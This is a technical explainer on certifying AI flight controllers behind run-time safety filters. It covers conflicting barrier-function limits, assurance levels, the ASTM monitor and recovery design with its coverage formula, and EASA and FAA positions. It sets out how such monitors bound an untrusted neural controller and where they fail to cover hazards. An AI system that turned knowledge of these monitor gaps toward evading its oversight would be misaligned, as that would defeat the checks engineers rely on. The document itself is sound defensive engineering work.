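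Several requirements concern data from the leader. The elements of each position report must come from the same moment, both aircraft must check them for plausibility, and the wingman must tolerate small delays. If the aircraft are closing at 50 feet per second, for example, a report half a second old misplaces the leader by 25 feet relative to the wingman. If a fault keeps the filter from correcting a dangerous command, it must also alert the safety pilot and trigger an automatic handover.

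The filter does not enforce some of the rules that the network learns in training, and the safety pilot has to know this. Within 500 feet, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and fly no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can see it. It should also stay out of the leader's jet wash. Crossing the wash briefly may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control.

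STPA produces requirements but does not estimate probabilities. The analysis does not specify how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene needlessly, or how much buffer it needs inside the safety trips. It also assumes that the pilots or ground crew will notice whenever the test moves outside foreseeable conditions. That is plausible for a daytime test with two people in the aircraft and others watching from a control room, but much less plausible for an operational drone.

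### When the limits conflict

Even when each limit has a valid proof, a filter may be unable to satisfy all of them at once. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require mathematical evidence that the barrier functions are "co-solvable as a group", meaning that a command that satisfies all of them always exists.

The load factor margin gives a simple example. An F-16 is flying level at its altitude floor at 200 meters per second, straight towards a geofence 1,100 meters away. Ignoring the time needed to roll, a level turn at 4 g takes 1,053 meters and keeps the aircraft inside the geofence. With the cap lowered to 3.7 g, the turn takes 1,145 meters. A steeper bank would tighten the turn but take the aircraft through the floor. Unless it slows down, it has to cross the geofence, drop below the floor or exceed the cap.

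Inside its safe set, Guardrails avoids conflicts between limits because a single recovery maneuver must satisfy the fence, floor and ceiling together. Incompatible limits therefore make the safe set smaller, so the filter intervenes earlier. The method cannot help if a gust, a new geofence or another aircraft suddenly puts the aircraft outside the set.

The filter then has to decide which limit to break. An optimizing filter that finds no solution may otherwise stop working without warning, as happened in the Georgia Tech ship-spotting simulator when danger zones overlapped. The penalties that Molnar and Ames use guarantee an answer, but it may be a poor one. Suppose the aircraft must climb at 10 feet per second or more to miss another aircraft, while a ceiling allows no climb at all. With penalties p₁ and p₂ on the squares of the two violations, and no other consideration, the best climb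 rate is

10 · p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

Equal penalties for breaking the two limits produce a climb of 5 feet per second, which breaks the ceiling limit and is still too slow to avoid the collision. Making the collision penalty 99 times larger raises the climb to 9.9 feet per second, just short of the 10 needed. Giving the collision limit strict priority produces the full 10 feet per second and breaks only the ceiling limit.

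## Certifying a filter and the controller beneath it

An aviation authority must approve a filter before an airliner can use it. The authority's requirements depend on the consequences of failure, so engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked wrongly, and they put each outcome in a hazard class. The class determines how often the failure may happen and how much evidence engineers must produce for the software and hardware that could cause it. Five design assurance levels, A to E, grade the evidence required. The table gives the usual scheme for airliners.

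| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | Higher rates allowed | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

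ARP4754, a guideline from the standards body SAE, covers how to assign assurance levels to an aircraft's systems and their parts, based on the aircraft's functions. DO-178C sets out what each level means for software, and DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware. A mistake in assigning the levels undermines the work that follows. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", and that rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

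For software, engineers use the level in place of a failure rate. Pumps wear out at random, so engineers can estimate how often they fail, but a programming error is present from the first flight and nobody can count the errors that remain. DO-178C therefore sets objectives for the development work, 71 at level A and 26 at level D. Engineers trace each written requirement, such as "the commanded load factor shall not exceed 4 g", to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes code that serves none. They then measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. The tests must run every statement at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

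### Why neural networks fit badly

A neural network breaks most of this chain. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the difficulties from the point of view of three manufacturers, Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. One is the missing link between requirements and code, described earlier. Another is that test coverage stops being informative. When tests run 60 percent of an ordinary program, engineers can see which 40 percent is untested. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. Engineers also train networks on powerful computers and fly them on small ones, and the two versions can differ slightly.

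EASA proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Its *Concept Paper* (Issue 2, March 2024) defines this as the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Applicants must show that their data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and must quantify how well the network will perform on inputs it was not trained on. The second requirement is hard to meet at the higher levels, and EASA acknowledges that it has no accepted method of showing compliance with some objectives at those levels.

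### The argument for certifying the filter

A filter can avoid this problem. If a small monitor and a recovery function can prevent the accident whatever the network does, the authority can demand level A evidence for those two parts and less for the network. Under Nagarajan and colleagues' rule, the applicant first determines which level the controller's function requires, and the filter's parts must then meet that level.

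ARP4754 already contains a limited form of this argument. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent functions both go wrong, ARP4754A, the edition that ASTM cites, lets engineers develop one function at level A and the other at level C, or both at level B. A level A filter could therefore lower the level required of a flight controller from A to C. At level C, engineers must still trace requirements and show statement coverage, which they cannot do in the usual way for a neural network.

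ASTM's standard F3269-21 goes further because it is meant for controllers that lack the usual evidence altogether, including commercial products whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain, and automotive parts with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition to design assurance. This approach is also meant to let developers improve the controller quickly after certification, with little change to the approval. An applicant can also claim credit for whatever assurance the controller does have, an idea that Nagarajan and colleagues take from the NASA and FAA work on cheap autopilots.

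Run-time assurance does not certify the flight controller. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that it only makes the operation safe by bounding what the controller can do, and warn that readers easily mistake it for a way of certifying complex flight controllers.

### Bounds, thresholds and four scenarios

ASTM's design has two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", is the limit that the aircraft must never cross, and the inner one is the trigger threshold. The standard calls the space inside the threshold the nominal region and the space between the two boundaries the recovery region.

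For example, an AI autopilot might have to stay above 1,000 feet, with a threshold at 1,130 feet. The standard distinguishes four scenarios, all starting with the AI in control.

| Scenario | What happens | Who has control at the end |
|---|---|---|
| a | The aircraft stays above 1,130 feet | The AI |
| b | It sinks below 1,130 feet, the recovery function brings it back up, and the AI's commands are acceptable again | The AI |
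| c | It sinks below 1,130 feet and stays above 1,000, but cannot climb back or the AI keeps commanding a descent | The recovery function |
| d | It sinks below 1,000 feet | Nobody safely: the filter has failed |

Scenario c has the largest consequences for the designer. The aircraft is safe, but it still has to land, and the AI may never become fit to fly it again. If there is a pilot on board, the pilot can take over. Otherwise, the recovery function or another function provided by the designer must be able to end the flight safely.

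The threshold of 1,130 feet comes from the time that a recovery takes. ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 50 feet per second. The sensors and the monitor need 0.3 seconds, the switch 0.1 and the aircraft another 0.6 before it responds, so it sinks 50 feet in that second. A pull-up at 1.5 g then stops the descent in

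v²/(2a) = 50²/(2 × 16.1) ≈ 78 feet

which makes 128 feet in total. If the engineers had overlooked half a second of delay, the aircraft would end up about 23 feet below its limit. At 25 feet per second the same recovery needs only 44 feet, so a threshold that follows the descent rate would intervene less. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

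The standard separates what a designer "shall" do, which is mandatory, from what a designer "should" do, which is advice.

| Subject | Status | Instruction to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Mandatory | Quantify them and allow for their effect on every part |
| Transients | Mandatory | Make sure that switching causes no harmful jolt |
| Faults in the filter | Mandatory | Detect and handle them |
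| False alarms | Advice | Choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate, and write the rate into the specification |
| Chattering | Advice | Prevent frequent switching back and forth |
| Poor design | Advice | Do not use the filter to make up for a badly designed controller |

A filter with many nuisance activations could therefore comply with the standard. The engineers behind Auto GCAS took nuisance activations more seriously, since they put staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing a crash. Because ASTM was writing a general standard, it could hardly set one false alarm rate for both a delivery drone and a passenger aircraft, so the authority has to judge whether the applicant's rate is low enough.

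### Where the filter counts

A filter works only where it has both a monitor and a recovery function, and ASTM turns this condition into a formula. The designer lists the conditions in which each recovery function is safe, D_RF1, D_RF2 and so on, and the conditions in which each monitor can detect trouble, D_M1, D_M2 and so on. The filter's coverage is

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

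where ∪ means "or" and ∩ means "and". Suppose one recovery function is safe between 150 and 350 knots and another between 300 and 450, while one monitor works from 100 to 250 knots and another from 320 to 500. The recovery functions together cover 150 to 450 knots. The monitors leave a gap, so the coverage is 150 to 250 knots and 320 to 450 knots. The designer must keep the filter within its coverage, so the AI could fly in either range but could not accelerate from one to the other. A pilot or a certified autopilot would have to fly through the gap.

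The formula can overstate coverage when an aircraft faces several hazards. If the only monitor at 200 knots detects terrain and the only recovery function at that speed recovers from a stall, the formula counts 200 knots as covered, although the filter can deal with neither hazard. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more carefully, requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery function. Designers can avoid the problem by calculating coverage separately for each hazard.

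### One source or a mixture

ASTM requires the monitor to select exactly one source of commands at any time, and the switch to pass on only that source's commands. A blending filter does not obviously comply, because its command comes from two sources unless λ, the recovery maneuver's share, is 0 or 1. Optimizing filters raise a similar question, because the command they send can differ from both the request and the recovery maneuver.

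The rule makes a filter easier to analyze. Once the switch has selected the recovery function, the untrusted controller can't affect the flight controls, so engineers can study the recovery function by itself. In a blending filter, the untrusted command keeps some influence until λ reaches 1, so the safety argument has to hold for every command the controller might send.

The designer could comply by counting the mixer as the recovery function. The switch would pass the AI's command unchanged while λ is below, say, 0.01, and select the mixer above that. With commands limited to between 0.2 and 4 g, the jump at the switch would be less than 0.04 g. But the ASTM standard allows recovery functions to use only assured data, and the mixer needs the AI's command, which is not assured. The input manager can check that command, although the standard describes this check for commands going to the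 monitor. A plausible command could also pass the check and still be unwise, so the designer would have to prove that the mixer is safe for any plausible command. The theorem behind Guardrails proves this for a model of the aircraft.

A designer can also put an ordinary switch outside the blending filter and treat the AI and the filter together as the unassured part. Guardrails flew this way on the X-62A, inside the safety trips. This arrangement meets the one-source rule, but only the outer switch would count as evidence of safety, even though blending would make trips rarer.

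An applicant could also argue the case separately, since ASTM expects users to adapt its design and accepts that some systems will not fit it. A blending filter would have a strong advantage because it changes commands gradually and so easily satisfies the mandatory rule against jolts, which is the harder rule for a switch to meet.

### EASA

A flight controller whose failure could destroy an airliner needs level A. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning at level A or B. The paper limited unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, to level D and left reinforcement learning, the method behind the dogfighting AI on the X-62A, for a later issue.

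The filter argument might bring a network down to level C, but the paper also says that EASA allows no reduction in level for items within an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a network together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A designer therefore cannot put a monitor inside that package and claim a lower level for the network. The rule does not mention a filter outside the package. If EASA gave credit for one at level A, the whole package could drop to level C, which the initial limit permits. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule more strictly, saying that a network gets no reduction just because it is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to settle this with EASA before relying on a filter.

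Run-time monitors fit within one of the concept paper's four "building blocks", which deals with the risk that remains when engineers cannot fully explain or verify a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them among the methods under study as acceptable evidence. A monitor would therefore add to learning assurance, whereas ASTM would allow it to replace much of the assurance.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and Unmanned Airspace reports that reinforcement learning will be covered later. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and bars them from learning in operation. Developers may update a network only through a controlled and documented process, so they would have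 much less freedom to improve the controller after certification. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable on board aircraft. A filter would not resolve that objection, because the network beneath it would still be opaque.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, the draft allows an independent "operational oversight system" to replace a watching human. Such a system is close to a run-time filter. The essay also describes a one-level reduction for AI that makes flying safer overall, though the reduction does not apply to the most catastrophic failures. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August,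 and concept papers are not binding.

Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA was turning to requirements for individual areas of aviation. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each area. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

### The FAA

The FAA has written less general guidance and prefers to learn from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it, the agency calls for starting with functions of low criticality and using existing processes wherever they work. It also gives "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, priority over "learning" AI, which keeps changing in flight.

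Authorities mainly use special conditions and issue papers for designs they did not foresee when writing their rules. The FAA used a special condition for the A380's hard limits. An issue paper records how the FAA and an applicant have agreed to show that a new design complies. EASA has similar tools, and its *AI Roadmap 2.0* reported in 2023 that certification projects were already using the agency's AI guidance through special conditions.

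Collins Aerospace went through the issue paper process with a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only level D. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply. The FAA did not relax the normal requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger system. This is a precedent for approving a neural network based on evidence about the network itself, but not for relying on a filter.

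Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, contributed to ASTM's standard the example described earlier, an AI autopilot with two fallbacks. That autopilot learns in flight, so it goes beyond the fixed networks that the roadmap would approve first. The example shows that people at the FAA take the approach seriously, but it doesn't commit the agency to anything.

Certification rules are looser for drones. In the United States, drones under 55 pounds can fly under the FAA's part 107 without an airworthiness certificate, so nobody has to approve their controllers. In August 2025 the FAA proposed part 108 for flights beyond the operator's sight, under which manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards. In Europe, the requirements for many drones depend on the risk of the particular operation, and a filter can keep the drone within the conditions that the risk assessment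 assumed. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German feasibility study of a cargo drone that would fly only over unpopulated land. If the drone crossed its geofence, an independent monitor would end the flight before the drone reached people. Deliberately ending the flight is an acceptable recovery because nobody is on board, so this argument does not apply to airliners.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

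Manufacturers want one process that both authorities accept, and SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft adds a development process for machine learning between the existing guidance for systems and the standards for software and hardware. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on A and B.

The draft leaves system-level safety assessment largely unchanged, so credit for a run-time filter would have to come through ARP4754. The new standard would then govern the network at the assurance level assigned after that credit. A level A filter around a level C network would fit this division well, provided that the authorities accept the lower level for the network.

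Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard to be published in mid-2026, but *GURU* (2026), a paper from November, still describes it as in development. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for the agency's own rules. The FAA objects that it concentrates on how developers build a network. The FAA would rather measure properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes after a small change in the input. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification and flight deck automation.

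### No known approval of an AI flight controller

As of late 2026, no civil authority is known to have approved an AI flight controller on the basis of a run-time filter. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists assistance to aircrew among the uses that developers are exploring and places more advanced automation in the longer term. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to give its first formal approvals of any AI by the end of 2025, but under guidance that excludes levels A and B. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for AI that acts under human oversight, and none before 2050 for AI that acts alone. These dates are secondhand, and the technology may well be ready sooner.

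None of the existing examples is an AI controller in service behind a safety filter. Auto GCAS is in service, but on aircraft flown by human pilots. The AI on the X-62A controlled a real fighter behind a filter, but in military flight tests with a safety pilot on board. The Collins network, which has an agreed route to civil approval, does not control anything.

EASA does accept this logic elsewhere. In its September paper, it proposes that AI tools used by aviation companies may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies their outputs. A filter checks outputs independently but not fully, because it tests only whether a command is safe, not whether it is right.

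### Hazards that no limit describes

The filter argument works only for hazards that engineers can write as a limit and that the aircraft can escape with a known maneuver. A controller that lines up with an occupied taxiway instead of the runway stays within every limit on speed, bank and load factor until it lands. The table applies the ARP4754 rule to four possible errors, with illustrative hazard classes.

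| Error by the AI controller | Hazard class | Covered by a filter? | Level the controller still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls beyond the structural limit | Catastrophic | Yes, with a load factor cap | C |
| Descends towards a mountain | Catastrophic | Yes, with an automatic pull-up | C |
| Lines up with an occupied taxiway | Catastrophic | No | A |
| Cruises at an inefficient altitude | Minor | No | D |

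A controller's required level is the highest entry in the last column. This controller needs level A despite its two filters, because a single catastrophic hazard that neither filter covers is enough to require it.

Designers can narrow the AI's task. If the AI flies only in cruise and hands over before the approach, the taxiway row no longer applies and level C is enough. Designers can also write more hazards as limits than one might expect. For example, running out of fuel becomes a limit if a monitor compares the remaining fuel with the amount needed to reach the nearest suitable airport.

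To catch errors of perception, developers are building monitors that watch the network's inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) sorts these monitors by the risks they address and applies them to landing by camera. A monitor might detect an image unlike the training data, but an image of a taxiway in clear weather can resemble that data. The network's own uncertainty estimates can't replace an independent check. *GURU* points out that they get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when such a check matters most. So the reply works for a limited task in the air, but much less well for a controller that has to interpret images.

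### The burden on sensors and recovery functions

A filter also moves the burden of proof to other parts of the aircraft. Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the filter fails to catch one error in a million. The combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

which meets the limit for a catastrophe. Now suppose that both rely on one sensor, which fails once in 10 million hours in a way that misleads the AI and hides the error from the filter. The total rises to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the sensor. Improving the AI would make no noticeable difference.

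Supporters can answer that engineers know how to certify sensors and recovery functions because these are conventional technology. That is true for load factor and altitude, but less true for obstacles that only a camera and a neural network can recognize, since the monitor is not normally allowed to use the network's outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose a design that lets monitors use those outputs while keeping their formal guarantees. Their work addresses autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, so an aviation authority would want to see it applied to aircraft.

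The recovery function can also become complex. A pull-up that lasts a few seconds is easy to certify, but a function that must fly a pilotless aircraft to an airport and land it is a second autopilot. The applicant has to develop it to the assurance level the controller would have needed without the filter. For passenger aircraft, the filter then saves the cost of certifying the AI, but the applicant still has to pay for a complete conventional system.

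### When interventions are dangerous

An intervention can cause harm. A sudden pull-up can injure passengers not wearing seat belts, or carry the aircraft into the path of another. Suppose one intervention in 10 million ends in a catastrophe, because the recovery fails or the maneuver causes a collision. To stay within the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the controller may then trigger the filter at most once every 100 hours.

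This is a strong reason for ASTM's advice against using a filter to make up for poor design, and arguably a reason to make the advice mandatory. But it also gives the applicant something that flight tests can settle. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the controller triggers its filter less than once in 100 hours takes about

ln(20) × 100 ≈ 300 hours

without an intervention. A test program can do that in a few weeks, as long as the hours resemble normal service. Developers would have to repeat the test each time they retrain the network, because a new version might rely on the filter more than the old one did.
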